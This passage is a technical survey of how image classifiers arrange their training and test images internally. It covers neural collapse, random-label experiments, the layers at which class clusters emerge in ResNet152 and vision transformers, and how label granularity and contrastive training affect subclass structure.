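Collapse within a class follows from the convexity of the loss. When the last layer's weights are fixed, each image labelled "dog" adds a cross-entropy term and a penalty to the total loss, and both depend only on that image's activation vector. Their sum is the same function for every dog. It is strictly convex, because cross-entropy is convex in the activations and the squared penalty is strictly convex, so it has a single lowest point, where all dogs must be at the optimum. The penalty also removes any spread in the 503 idle directions of a ResNet-18, since activations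 there increase the loss without improving the prediction.

The spacing of the means is harder to explain. The formula treats all classes alike, whether they are dogs or lorries. Zhu and his co-authors prove that every optimum has the simplex arrangement if the classes have equal numbers of examples and the layer has at least as many activations as classes. With more activations than classes, the problem also has no local minima worse than the optimum where training could get stuck.

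Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) note in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* that the simplified loss in this argument doesn't depend on the input pictures, which suggests that the labels alone determine the collapse. Zhu and colleagues fixed the last layer's weights in a simplex arrangement before training and trained only the remaining layers, so which direction belonged to "cat" and which to "lorry" was arbitrary. These networks still reached about the same accuracy as ordinary ones, and a ResNet-50 trained this way got around 95% on CIFAR-10. A classifier evidently doesn't need to place similar classes near each other to do well.

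Unlike this simplified model, real training applies weight decay to all the weights and not to the activations, although Zhu and his co-authors got similar results both ways (78.4% and 77.9% test accuracy on CIFAR-10). A more serious limitation is that the model includes activations only for training images, so it makes no predictions about new ones.

### When the labels mean nothing

If the labels alone produce collapse, it should also occur with labels that have nothing to do with the pictures. Zhu and his co-authors tested this by replacing the label of every CIFAR-10 training image with a random one, so "class 3" contained a random mix of frogs, lorries, ships and cats. They trained ResNet-18 networks and simple four-layer networks of several widths on these labels.

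Networks that were wide enough memorised the labels and reached zero training error. Their features also collapsed, more so in the wider networks. Images that shared only a random label ended up close together, and the ten arbitrary classes moved apart.

This experiment matters most for interpreting training clusters. Every score that compares a layer of such a network with its training labels would be high, including the distance ratio, neighbour agreement, the ARI and the accuracy of a linear probe on the training images. Shuffling the labels as a control would not expose the problem, because the shuffling happens after training. The score would be near perfect with the training labels and at chance with the shuffled ones, so a researcher would wrongly conclude that the network had found ten real categories.

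Tight clusters of training images therefore show that a network has fitted its labels, not that it has learned a concept. *On the Implicit Bias Towards Minimal Depth of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) similarly concludes that collapse cannot indicate whether a network generalises, and looks for better evidence in the earlier layers.

The result also does not prove that an ordinary classifier merely memorises. A network trained on real labels may collapse too, even if it uses features that most dogs share. The two cases differ on images that the network has not seen. A network trained on real labels should place a new photograph of a frog near the other frogs, while one trained on random labels has no correct cluster for it.

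### Images outside the training set

Researchers disagree on whether collapse extends to such images. Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, argue that it does. For two classes with means μ₁ and μ₂, they measure

V = (Var₁ + Var₂) / (2‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²),

where Var is the mean squared distance of a class's points from their mean. V translates into the distances used earlier. If both classes have the same variance, the mean squared distance between classes divided by that within a class is 1 + 1/(2V). For V = 0.5 the result is 2, and for V = 0.01 it is 51.

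They prove that if V is small on the training images of two classes, it is also likely to be small on new images of those classes, provided the training set is large enough and the class means stay well apart. The allowance for error typically shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of training images. In their experiments, convolutional networks learned between 5 and 60 classes from four datasets. During training, V fell on held-out images as well as on the training images. It also fell on classes absent from training, though it mostly stayed much higher.

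Hui and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion, partly because they define collapse more strictly. They require the spread to go to zero as training continues, for a training set of any fixed size. For new images, they distinguish *strong* collapse, where every image goes to the point of its correct class (more precisely, its most probable class), from *weak* collapse, where every image goes to one of the class points, perhaps the wrong one.

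Strong collapse is untenable as a general claim. If it were true, anyone could read the best possible answer for every new image from the activations of a network trained on only ten images. Weak collapse is possible, since an engineer could add a layer that outputs only the network's decision. But for it to occur in ordinary networks, they would have to map a continuous range of pictures onto a handful of points.

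Hui and her co-authors trained ResNet, DenseNet and VGG networks on five of the datasets that Papyan's group had used. The spread was much larger on the test images than on the training images, and it did not become negligible on the test images in any setting. Weak collapse also failed, although by a smaller margin, in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 that they examined more closely.

Late in training, Papyan's networks nearly always assigned a test image to the class whose mean was nearest. The ResNet for CIFAR-10 had a test accuracy of 89.4%, so roughly one test image in ten must have been nearest to the mean of a wrong class. On ImageNet, where the ResNet's accuracy was 64.5%, the share was more than one in three.

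The two groups' findings are compatible. The spread on new images falls during training, as Galanti and his co-authors report, but stays above zero, as Hui and her co-authors report. I think the strict definition is right for the word "collapse", but a category doesn't have to shrink to a point to count as a group. The size of V matters more here than its limit, and moderate values can be enough, although they guarantee little by themselves. The most general bound that Galanti and colleagues give for the error of a nearest-mean classifier is about 16(k − 1)V for k classes. With ten classes, this bound is uninformative unless V is below 0.007, but they derive much better bounds for classes with a regular shape.

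Tightness on the training images is a poor guide to tightness on new ones. When Hui and her co-authors increased the CIFAR-10 training set from 12,500 to 50,000 images, the spread at the end of training fell on test images but rose on training images. They caution that the training spread might reach zero in every case if training continued forever. Still, ranking these networks by their training clusters alone would have put them in the wrong order for test images.

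Complete collapse on new images would also erase the differences between kinds of picture within a class. Suppose a network is trained on ten kinds of picture, five of animals and five of objects, but learns only the two classes "animal" and "object". If every new image landed on one of two points, a classifier working from that layer could correctly name at most two of the ten kinds. Hui and her co-authors tested a less extreme case with eight kinds of picture. They saved networks at different stages of two-class training, then fine-tuned each one on the original eight classes. Networks that had collapsed more before fine-tuning did worse. Real networks don't collapse completely, and Yang and colleagues found that differences between the original kinds of picture can survive within a collapsed class.

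### Even spacing and similarity between classes

If the class means are all exactly the same distance apart, cats are as far from dogs as from cars, so a fully collapsed network would fail the test of relations between categories. Papyan and his co-authors present the equal spacing as an advantage, because it makes every pair of classes equally prone to confusion. But the most thoroughly trained layer would then have lost the similarities between human concepts.

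It is less certain whether real networks get that far. In the 2020 experiments the angles between class means became steadily more alike, but this does not show that the differences vanish. Recent papers give some reasons for doubt, mostly by citing other work. *Optical-Guided Neural Collapse for SAR Few-Shot Class Incremental Learning* (2026), which deals with radar images, cites an argument that practical networks rarely reach perfect collapse without extra penalties or constraints during training (regularisation). *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026), a study of networks that learn modular arithmetic, cites theoretical models with several free layers instead of one. In these models the even arrangement is not always the best solution, because weight decay across several layers favours activations that use few dimensions.

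An even arrangement of C classes needs C − 1 dimensions, so a preference for fewer dimensions would work against it. Ten class means could instead lie around a circle of radius 1, in only two dimensions. A straight line could still separate each mean from the other nine, so a linear last layer could tell the classes apart. Neighbouring means would be 0.62 apart and opposite means 2 apart. Some classes would therefore be more similar than others, but cats would not necessarily be next to dogs.

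These arguments are about what can happen, so measuring the angles between the class means in a large current classifier would be better evidence. The measurement would have to be precise, because rank correlation depends only on the order of the distances. For ten evenly spaced means of length 1, every distance is 1.49. If training left cats and dogs 1.48 apart and cats and lorries 1.50 apart, the silhouette score would hardly change, but the order would match human judgement. Differences this small could also come from the random starting weights. Training the same network several times would help to check this, since an order that reflects the pictures should recur.

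## At which layer the groups appear

ImageNet classes hardly separate in the raw pixels, but they separate almost completely in the last hidden layer of a well-trained classifier, at least for the training images. Published findings on where this separation develops range from a little at every layer to nearly all of it in the last ten layers.

### Density peaks in a 152-layer network

Doimo and colleagues give the most detailed account of a sudden change. They took 90,000 photographs from ImageNet's training set, 300 from each of 300 randomly chosen classes, and passed them through ResNet152, a classifier already trained on all 1,000 classes. Nearly all ImageNet photographs show either an animal or an artefact (a human-made object such as a ship or a bottle), in roughly equal numbers. At several layers, they measured neighbour agreement among the 30 nearest neighbours and searched for density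 peaks.

The search begins with an estimate of how crowded the space around each image is. Doimo (2025), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, gives the formula. (This is his doctoral thesis, which dates from 2022 and adds more networks and tests to the earlier study.) The density around an image is

ρ = k / (N · ω_d · r^d),

where r is the distance to the image's kth nearest neighbour, N is the number of images, and ω_d · r^d is the volume of a ball of radius r in d dimensions. The exponent d is the layer's *intrinsic dimension*, the number of directions in which the data vary locally. It typically lies between 10 and 100, even where a layer has around 100,000 activations. Because of this exponent, small differences in distance matter a great deal. If d is 20 and one image's 30th neighbour is 3.5% closer than another's, its density is twice as high.

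The method then groups the images around density peaks and merges peaks that chance could explain. The researchers use the labels only afterwards, to compare the peaks with the classes using the ARI.

At the input, most images belong to one of two peaks, which roughly divide the light pictures from the dark ones. This grouping is useless for telling a ship from a spider, and by layer 34 it has gone, leaving a single peak. Two large peaks appear again at layer 97, one with more animals and the other with more artefacts. They last until layer 142, where they hold 97% of the images, and then break up within a few layers:

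| Layer | Density peaks | Neighbour agreement | ARI with the 300 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | two large ones, light and dark pictures | near 0 | 0 |
| 34 | one | near 0 | 0 |
| 97 | two large ones, partly animals and artefacts | near 0 | 0 |
| 142 | the same two | 0.10 | 0 |
| 145 | the first small groups of similar classes | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 148 | more groups and some single classes | 0.5 | 0.12 |
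| 151 | many single classes | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Output | roughly one per class | 0.83 | 0.55 |

One of the peaks at layer 145 contains Samoyeds, keeshonds and chows, and another contains beach wagons, convertibles and minivans. By layer 148, iPods and piggy banks have peaks of their own.

The neighbourhoods change just as abruptly. Through most of the network, about 95% of an image's nearest neighbours stay the same from one layer to the next, and replacing half of them takes 20 to 30 layers. After layer 142, a single layer replaces 45% of them. At layer 151, though, some images have neighbours almost entirely from their own class, while others still have almost none from theirs.

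### How good the match is

The animal and artefact peaks match those two broad categories only modestly, with an ARI of 0.22. For two equally large clusters and two equally large categories, the ARI is close to (2p − 1)², where p is the share of images in the right cluster. An ARI of 0.22 then means that about 73% of images are in the right cluster, compared with 50% under random assignment. The match is similarly modest in VGG19, an older network. At the layer where its peaks matched the broad categories best, 70% of the images in one large peak showed animals and 57% of those in the other showed objects.

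After layer 142 the ARI for animals and artefacts falls back to 0, but in the output layer the peaks for animals and the peaks for artefacts still lie mostly on different sides of the space. The ARI can be low even when no cluster contains both animals and artefacts, because it also penalises a clustering for splitting a category. For example, 300 perfect clusters, one per class, would score only about 0.007 against a division into animals and artefacts.

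The rise to 0.55 needs more caution, because every photograph came from the training set and every class was one the network had learned to name. Networks gather their training images by class even when the labels are random. The result shows where ResNet152 brings its training images together, and new photographs might group less tightly or at other layers. (The broad split at layer 97 is a little different, since no training label said "animal" or "artefact".)

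Doimo also ran the images through a ResNet152 with random weights. This network had between 50 and 100 peaks at each layer he examined, but more than 85% of the images were in clusters of over 1,000 images. In the last two blocks of layers, it had far fewer peaks than the trained network, so the many small peaks near the output come from training.

The number of peaks also depends on how the density is estimated. With 30 neighbours for every image, the input layer has four peaks, two of which hold most of the pictures. Doimo later used an estimator that chooses the number of neighbours for each image, usually fewer than 30, and found 49 peaks for the same pixels. With the new estimator and a copy of ResNet152 that he had trained himself, the ARI at the output was 0.44 instead of 0.55. The single peak at layer 34 was found at one level of smoothing, and less smoothing might split it.

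### Why linear probes show a gradual change

Linear probes give a very different result. Alain and Bengio attached one after each of the 16 blocks of ResNet-50, a shallower relative of ResNet152, and tested the probes on validation images. The error was 94% after the first block, 76% after the seventh, 51% after the thirteenth and 31% after the last. It rose at only one block, by one percentage point. In Inception v3, a network with a different design, the error also fell smoothly with depth.

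These probes used only part of the information in each layer. For ResNet-50, Alain and Bengio averaged each feature over all positions in the picture, and for Inception v3 they kept 1,000 randomly chosen activations per layer, out of as many as 426,320. Access to the whole layer might help a probe more at some depths than at others. Still, these choices are unlikely to explain such a regular trend in two networks.

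The trend is surprising because the training loss requires linear separability only at the last layer. Later layers also can't add information about the class. If a layer computes Z from Y, and Y comes from the picture X, then Z contains no more information about X than Y does. With depth, the existing information becomes easier for a linear classifier to use. Alain and Bengio don't explain why the improvement is so even.

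Doimo ruled out differences in networks and images as the cause of the disagreement by training probes on the ResNet152 activations from his own study. He trained them on 75,000 of the 90,000 photographs and tested them on the other 15,000. The probes' accuracy on the 300 classes rose almost linearly from the early layers to layer 151, including all the layers where the ARI was zero. A probe that distinguished animals from objects also improved steadily, then levelled off around layer 124.

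The same activations change gradually when measured with a probe and suddenly when measured with the density-peak method. A probe uses the labels and can divide a space that the images fill evenly, while the density-peak method can separate two groups only if few images lie between them. In the earlier example of two classes 5 units apart in 768 dimensions, a flat boundary was right 99.4% of the time, although the distances barely reflected the classes. The middle layers of ResNet152 seem similar, in that a probe can separate classes there before the density-peak method can.

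Neighbour agreement doesn't require a gap, but it can jump for another reason. Suppose that the squared distances from one of the 90,000 photographs to photographs of other classes follow a normal distribution. The squared distances to the 299 others in its own class follow the same distribution, shifted down by g standard deviations. If g doubles at regular intervals through the network, the expected share of its own class among the 30 nearest neighbours changes like this:

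| Shift g, in standard deviations | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour agreement | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 1.00 |

Photographs of other classes outnumber those of the same class by 300 to 1, so some of them will be very close by chance. A moderate shift therefore changes agreement little. Once the shift exceeds the chance variation, agreement rises from almost none to almost complete in two steps, even though the shift itself grows at a constant rate.

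This constant growth matches a proposed *law of equi-separation*, under which each layer of a trained network improves the separation of the classes by about the same factor. If each layer halves the spread within classes relative to the spread between them, eight layers reduce that ratio to 1/256 of its original value. The evidence includes plain networks with 4, 8 and 20 layers, trained on Fashion-MNIST with three different algorithms. The University of Basel's *What a folding ruler can tell us about neural networks* similarly describes classification as a process in which cats and dogs become more distinct layer by layer, and presents a simple model that reproduces the main features of deep networks.

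Fashion-MNIST has only ten classes, though, and the number of classes may matter a lot. With ten equal classes, neighbour agreement is about 0.1 by chance, so it has less far to rise. When Doimo and his co-authors trained ResNet152 on easier datasets, the rise was no longer sharp. For MNIST's handwritten digits, agreement was already 0.78 in the pixels and reached 1 by layer 34. For CIFAR-10, and for a harder version of MNIST with digits of varying size in random positions, it grew gradually from layer 34 onwards. They attribute the sharp change on ImageNet to the complexity of the task. Depth probably contributes too, because in the ten convolutional networks they compared, the rise tended to come later and more abruptly in the deeper ones.

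Measures of neural collapse mostly support the gradual account. In *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, Parker, Onal and colleagues (2023) found some collapse in most intermediate layers across a range of architectures and datasets, usually more in the deeper layers. According to *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (2022), the deepest layers typically have less spread within classes than the intermediate layers, but do not reach exact collapse. It also criticises earlier theory for hiding this progress through the layers, since a model that treats the last layer's activations as free variables has no earlier layers. Cohen and colleagues likewise found that training makes classes more separable across the layers of two older classifiers, AlexNet and VGG-16.

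When groups appear during training also depends on the measure. Neighbour agreement at the output of Doimo's ResNet152 rose mostly in the first 13 of 90 passes through the training data, while the ARI grew steadily until the end, reaching about 0.45. Images first gained neighbours of their own class, and separate peaks formed later. The same order holds across the layers of the trained network. At layer 148, half of the average image's neighbours share its class, but the ARI is still only 0.12.

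### Convolutional networks and transformers

ResNet152, VGG19 and AlexNet are *convolutional* networks. Each of their early units responds to a small patch of the picture, and the same weights apply at every position. A *vision transformer* (ViT) instead cuts the picture into square patches, turns each patch into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks in which every patch can influence every other. The network computes its answer from an additional vector, the *class token*.

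Doimo analysed a vision transformer with 24 blocks, representing each photograph as a point given by the class token's 1,024 activations. Neighbour agreement increased more gradually than in the convolutional networks. It was about 0.4 by block 12, stayed near 0.58 between blocks 15 and 19, and ended at 0.75. The density peaks also appeared earlier. Around block 7, a cluster of 7,000 images (80% animals) and another of 11,000 (90% animals) had separated from the rest, but 40,000 images remained in one mixed peak. Between blocks 13 and 18, about a sixth of the images lay in more than 150 smaller clusters, almost none of which mixed animals and objects.

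The networks also differ in how their training images are arranged at the output:

| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet | Neighbour agreement at the output | ARI with the 300 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| VGG19 | 74.2% | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| ResNet152 | 78.8% | 0.83 | 0.44 to 0.55 |
| Vision transformer | 85% | 0.75 | 0.55 |

VGG19 has high neighbour agreement but a much lower ARI because most of its photographs belong to large peaks that combine several classes. An image inside such a peak can still have the right neighbours. The vision transformer has about 605 clusters for 300 classes, so many of its classes are split across several clusters.

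The comparison between transformers and convolutional networks is not quite like for like, so it doesn't establish that transformers group images earlier. Each transformer block contains several processing steps, so a good deal of computation has already happened by block 12 of 24. Doimo adds that the transformer's activations have a lower intrinsic dimension, which makes separate peaks easier for the method to detect. He also used a single token from the transformer but the whole layer from the convolutional networks. That token's vector is dedicated to the final answer, so it may well be organised by class sooner than the vectors for the patches.

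Athreya and Rosen found much later grouping in another vision transformer. Their main test used a 12-layer ViT-B/16 fine-tuned on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. They took 200 test images, 20 from each class, and at each layer joined all images closer than a chosen linking distance, measured by the angle between activation vectors. They scored the resulting clusters on purity, which falls when a cluster mixes classes, and *homogeneity*, which falls when a class is split across clusters. Homogeneity is the fraction of images that lie in the cluster containing the most images of their class.

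| ViT-B/16 layer | Clusters | Purity | Homogeneity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 199 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| 7 | 180 | 0.97 | 0.14 |
| 9 | 159 | 0.96 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 52 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 11 | 33 | 0.96 | 0.87 |

Homogeneity rises at layer 10, which shows the classes coming together. Purity can't identify this layer, since it is already perfect at layer 0. It is perfect there only because nearly every image is its own cluster, and in that case homogeneity is 10/200, or 0.05, its lowest possible value. Unlike the ImageNet photographs in Doimo's study, these images were not in the network's training set, so the grouping in the last two layers is not just a fit to that set.

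But homogeneity depends on the linking distance, which Athreya and Rosen chose using the labels. At each layer they used the distance with the highest value of 0.7 × purity + 0.3 × homogeneity. Leaving all 200 images separate scores 0.715 at any layer. Layer 9 scores only about 0.74, and a clustering with a purity of 0.80 and a homogeneity of 0.60 would have scored the same. A slight change in the activations could therefore have changed the reported homogeneity a lot. The combined score rises to about 0.90 at layer 10, so the jump is probably real, but the low homogeneity at earlier layers may understate how much the classes had already grouped together.

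The number of clusters also depends on the number of images. At the last layer, the method found 23 clusters among 250 images and 464 among 2,000, because larger samples contain more isolated points. After Athreya and Rosen removed the very small clusters, ten samples of 200 images each gave 9 or 10 clusters, which roughly matches the ten classes.

Several differences between the studies could explain why one transformer grouped its images from the middle layers onwards and the other only at the end. The datasets and training differed, and fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 may have reorganised mainly the last layers. The methods also differed. A single linking distance for a whole layer works poorly if some classes are more crowded than others, whereas Doimo's density estimate adapts to each image's surroundings. Running both methods on one network would help distinguish these explanations. Athreya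 and Rosen also tested a ResNet-50, whose classes merged at shorter linking distances than the transformer's. The ResNet-50 was also less accurate (89.5% against 96.0%), although it was fine-tuned on three times as many images, so its weaker grouping is not necessarily due to its convolutional design.

The training task can matter more than the architecture. Doimo's last network, Image GPT, is also a transformer, but it was trained without labels to generate pictures. Its neighbour agreement rose to 0.35 at layer 20, nearly as high as at the output of AlexNet, then fell to zero by the final layer. Looking for classes only in the last layer, as is natural with a classifier, would therefore miss this agreement. The ARI with the 300 classes was essentially zero at every layer.

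## Broad and narrow categories

In the middle layers of ResNet152, two large density peaks partly matched animals and artefacts, but the ARI with the 300 ImageNet classes was 0. Both comparisons use the same points but labels of different *granularity*, which is how broad or narrow the classes are (animal, dog, beagle). The same network can score perfectly at one granularity and poorly at another.

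### The same points at three levels

Suppose a layer holds 1,000 points in ten classes of 100, and the classes belong to two broad groups of five. If an algorithm finds two clusters that match the broad groups exactly, the ARI between the clusters and the broad labels is 1.

Scoring the same clusters against the ten narrow labels gives a very different result. Of the 499,500 pairs of points, 49,500 share a class and 249,500 share a cluster. The clusters don't split any class, so all 49,500 pairs that share a class also share a cluster. By chance, 49,500 × 249,500/499,500 = 24,725 pairs would share both. The average of the two pair counts is 149,500, and therefore

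ARI = (49,500 − 24,725) / (149,500 − 24,725) = 0.20.

Now suppose the algorithm finds twenty clusters, each containing half of one class. Then 24,500 pairs share a cluster, and all of them share a class. The expected number is 2,428 and the average of the counts is 37,000, which gives an ARI of 0.64 with the ten labels. The full set of combinations looks like this:

| Clustering | ARI with 2 broad groups | ARI with 10 classes | ARI with 20 half-classes |
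|---|---|---|---|
| 2 clusters | 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 10 clusters | 0.20 | 1 | 0.64 |
| 20 clusters | 0.10 | 0.64 | 1 |

No cluster in the table cuts across the hierarchy. Any score below 1 is due entirely to the difference between the number of clusters and the number of labels.

A score against broad labels can also be misleadingly high. Ten clusters that match the ten classes score 0.20 against any division of those classes into two sets of five, even a nonsensical one. Distance ratios can mislead in the same way. In complete neural collapse, each class shrinks to a point and the points are equally far apart. About 20% of the pairs within a broad group are then at distance zero, and the rest are as far apart as pairs from different groups. The distance ratio for the broad groups is therefore 1/0.80, or 1.25, although the layer contains no broad groups.

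Merging classes cannot lower neighbour agreement, because neighbours that share a narrow label also share the broad one. It also raises the level of agreement expected by chance, from about 0.1 to 0.5 in this example. A linear probe, however, can become less accurate. In the earlier example of four clumps at the corners of a square, a straight line can separate any one clump from the rest, but not a diagonal pair.

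### Ten kinds of picture under five labels

Researchers can also change how broad the labels are before training, as Yang and colleagues did with the ten classes of CIFAR-10. In their coarse version, two classes share each label: airplanes and dogs, automobiles and frogs, birds and horses, cats and ships, deer and trucks. These pairs follow from the order of the class list and have no meaning. The fine version splits each class in two at random, which gives 20 labels. The last layer would form five groups with the coarse labels and 20 with the fine ones if it depended only on the labels, and ten with either if it depended only on the pictures.

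They trained a ResNet-18 on each version and repeatedly computed the mean squared distance between each pair of original classes and within each class. Early in training, both networks moved towards ten groups. Groups matching the labels appeared later, and with the coarse labels the usual measures confirmed neural collapse onto five points. But even after 1,000 passes through the data, long after the training error had reached zero, airplanes were still closer to other airplanes than to dogs. In the network with 20 labels, the two random halves of a class stayed closer to each other than to other classes.

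Yang and his co-authors tested how much of the original division survived by trying to recover the ten classes from the coarse network. For each of the five labels, they reduced the activations of the training images to two dimensions with t-SNE and used k-means to find two clusters. They treated the ten clusters as labels and trained a linear probe on the full activations. They tested the probe on CIFAR-10's test images, tried every way of matching clusters to class names, and reported the best result. Accuracy was over 93%, about the same as for a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels.

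The researchers helped the procedure by specifying that each label covered two classes, which nobody would know about an unfamiliar dataset. Picking the best match probably mattered little. If the clusters had nothing to do with the classes, the probe would be right about half the time, and choosing the better match for each pair would add only about one percentage point.

The use of t-SNE matters more. Its neighbour weights adapt to the local scale, so the plot looks the same if all distances within a label shrink a thousandfold. k-means on the original activations might not have found the same clusters. But t-SNE didn't use the class names, and the network never saw these pictures, so t-SNE can't have created the agreement between clusters and classes. The 93% is therefore strong evidence that the last layer still distinguishes the ten classes, but not that they lie far apart. By distance,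 the layer has five main groups, and five clusters that matched them perfectly would have an ARI of only about 0.6 with the original classes.

Yang and colleagues also prove a related result for a small network with one hidden layer. The inputs come from four well-separated clusters, two for each label. After a limited amount of training, the hidden activations of two inputs from the same cluster are much closer together than those of inputs from different clusters with the same label. The random starting weights make some units respond positively to one cluster and negatively to the other cluster with the same label, and these signs stay the same during the training steps that the proof covers. The theorem helps explain why the original groups appear early, but the evidence that they persist comes from the experiment with 1,000 passes.

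The effect also depends on the network. DenseNet-121 showed it too, but a VGG network did not. Its images of airplanes merged with images of dogs as quickly and completely as with other images of airplanes, even at an early stage, and Yang and his co-authors have no explanation. Learning rate and weight decay affected how strongly the ten classes showed up in the networks that kept them.

### Why similar classes merge more easily

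People wouldn't normally group airplanes with dogs, so Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with broad classes that people might use. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, which its makers sorted into 20 superclasses of five. A ResNet-18 trained on the 20 superclasses separated some of the original classes and mixed others. Within one vehicle superclass, bicycles and motorcycles overlapped but lay apart from buses, pickup trucks and trains. Among the invertebrates, crabs and lobsters overlapped, while the other three classes were more distinct. When the researchers instead merged the 100 classes into 20 random groups, the original classes separated much better.

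These observations come from t-SNE plots, in which overlap is more trustworthy than a gap, but they still suggest that the random pairs in the first experiment were a favourable case. Airplanes and dogs share almost no visible features, so a network that must give them the same label probably has to detect each separately. Bicycles and motorcycles share features, such as two wheels and handlebars, that a network can use to detect both.

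In *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity*, Hong, Cui and colleagues (2023) turn this idea into a mathematical model. An ordinary picture in the model contains a feature common to its broad class, such as cats, and a feature specific to its narrow class, such as a breed. A hard picture lacks the common feature and contains distracting patterns. They prove that a two-layer network trained on broad labels learns the common features well but the specific ones poorly, because each specific feature appears in only a fraction of the pictures. The network therefore fails on hard pictures. With narrow labels, the specific features are as noticeable within their classes as the common ones, so the network learns both. The model assumes that all features are uncorrelated and equally strong, which isn't true of real images.

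*Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (2024) describes experiments on ImageNet21k, a larger version of ImageNet whose classes belong to WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings. Hong and his co-authors produced broader labels by following the path from an image's narrowest label up to the root and using the term at a chosen level. They trained a vision transformer on labels from several levels, then fine-tuned each version on the standard 1,000 ImageNet classes. Accuracy was highest with the narrowest labels. With only about 1,000 broad classes, the network was hardly better than one trained on the standard ImageNet alone, although it had seen about ten times as many images.

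In further tests on iNaturalist 2021, a collection of plant and animal photographs, Hong and colleagues found that narrower labels helped only when the label hierarchy was meaningful and the training labels fit the later task. They also measured accuracy after fine-tuning, which changes the activations. Their results therefore show that narrow labels produce more useful features, but are only indirect evidence of how the classes are arranged.

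Cars are another example. According to *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018), ImageNet contains 12,455 training pictures of cars, more than the specialised Stanford Cars dataset. But they are divided into 10 classes, such as "sports car", whereas Stanford Cars has 196 classes by make, model and year. Pretraining on ImageNet improved accuracy on Stanford Cars surprisingly little. This fits the theory, although the study did not test different labels on the same pictures.

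Whether a set of classes counts as narrow depends on the network. *Measuring Dataset Granularity* (2019) scores a dataset higher when its classes are easier to tell apart in a trained network's features. The paper scored a collection of dog breeds and a collection of bird species with two networks, keeping the labels the same. The dog breeds scored much higher with the network trained on ImageNet than with the one trained on an earlier version of iNaturalist, and the bird species showed the reverse.

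### Training that rewards collapse

Cross-entropy doesn't directly require the members of a class to have similar activations. *Supervised contrastive training* does. It compares the activation vectors of images, scaled to length 1, and rewards the network for placing images with the same label close together and images with different labels far apart. For an image x and another image x⁺ with the same label, one version of the loss is

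−log [ exp(f(x)·f(x⁺)/τ) / (exp(f(x)·f(x⁺)/τ) + Σ exp(f(x)·f(x⁻)/τ)) ].

Here f(x) is the scaled activation vector, τ is a constant, and the sum runs over images x⁻ with other labels. The loss is lowest under full neural collapse, when each class occupies a single point and the points are evenly spaced. Researchers call this *class collapse*. The unsupervised version uses an altered copy of x, such as a crop, as x⁺. Its loss is lowest when the images are spread evenly over the whole sphere.

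In *Perfectly Balanced*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2022) measured how this affects narrow classes by training networks on broad labels and then training linear probes to identify the narrow classes. For comparison, the table includes the limit under full collapse, where a probe can correctly identify only one narrow class per broad label.

| Dataset | Broad labels | Narrow classes | Limit under full collapse | Probe accuracy, supervised contrastive | Probe accuracy, unsupervised contrastive |
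|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals, vehicles) | 2 | 10 | 20% | 51.8% | 77.6% |
| MNIST (digits below 5, the rest) | 2 | 10 | 20% | 95.4% | 98.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 100 | 20% | 56.1% | 60.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 67 | 200 | 34% | 43.9% | 44.9% |

On all four datasets, the networks trained with broad labels did worse on narrow classes than those trained without labels. Chen and her co-authors argue that the gap is large on CIFAR-10 because it has only two broad labels, which makes collapse easier. MNIST doesn't fit this explanation well, since it also has two broad labels but loses only three points. Handwritten digits are already easy to separate by their pixels, which may explain the smaller loss. All the results are well above the limit, so collapse on new images was far from complete.

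The 51.8% on CIFAR-10 is also far below the 93% that Yang and colleagues got from five labels. The loss may be one reason. Others may be that Chen and her co-authors used fewer labels and that their labels grouped similar classes.

Spreading out a class does not by itself preserve the narrow classes within it. Chen and colleagues point out that the loss stays the same if two images with the same label swap places, so a spread-out "animal" class could have its cats and horses thoroughly mixed. To prevent this, an image's position has to depend on its content. One remedy is to pull altered copies of an image together while pushing apart different images with the same label. Another is to add activations from an *autoencoder*, a network that learns to reconstruct its own input. With both, accuracy on the narrow CIFAR-10 classes rose to 79.1%.

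The length of training matters too. Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, trained a ResNet-18 on the 20 superclasses of CIFAR-100 with the supervised contrastive loss and tracked how well a probe could name the 100 narrow classes in test images. Accuracy rose for about 200 passes through the data, with some classes reaching around 80%, and then fell. It ended at 26.1% on average, while accuracy on the superclasses never dropped. Mixing in the unsupervised loss at a weight of 20% raised accuracy on the narrow classes to 41.4%.

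The early rise matches what Yang and colleagues saw with cross-entropy, but here the network later lost most of the narrow classes. Xue and her co-authors show that the loss alone can't explain this. In a simplified linear model, every solution with the lowest loss collapses the training images, yet some of them still separate the subclasses of new images almost perfectly. The solution with the smallest weights doesn't separate them, and they suspect that ordinary training tends towards such simple solutions.

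On the same combination of labels, Chen's group reported 56.1% and Xue and colleagues reported 26.1%. The two groups used different versions of the loss and different training settings, so neither figure is typical of broad labels. *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) derives how much variation within a class the best solution retains and which settings keep that variation above zero. Its experiments agree with the formulas.

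### Subclasses that nobody labelled

In the experiments so far, the researchers knew the narrow classes and hid them from the network. In *No Subclass Left Behind*, Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) wanted to find subclasses that nobody had labelled. They were concerned that a classifier can have high overall accuracy and still fail on a rare subclass. For example, a model that screens skin images might miss one dangerous kind of lesion.

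They argue that if a network is much less accurate on one subclass than on another, the two must be distributed differently in its feature space. The network's output depends only on the activations in its last hidden layer, so if two subclasses had the same distribution there, the network would make errors equally often on both. A subclass with more errors must therefore have more of its activations on the wrong side of the decision boundary, at least partly apart from the rest.

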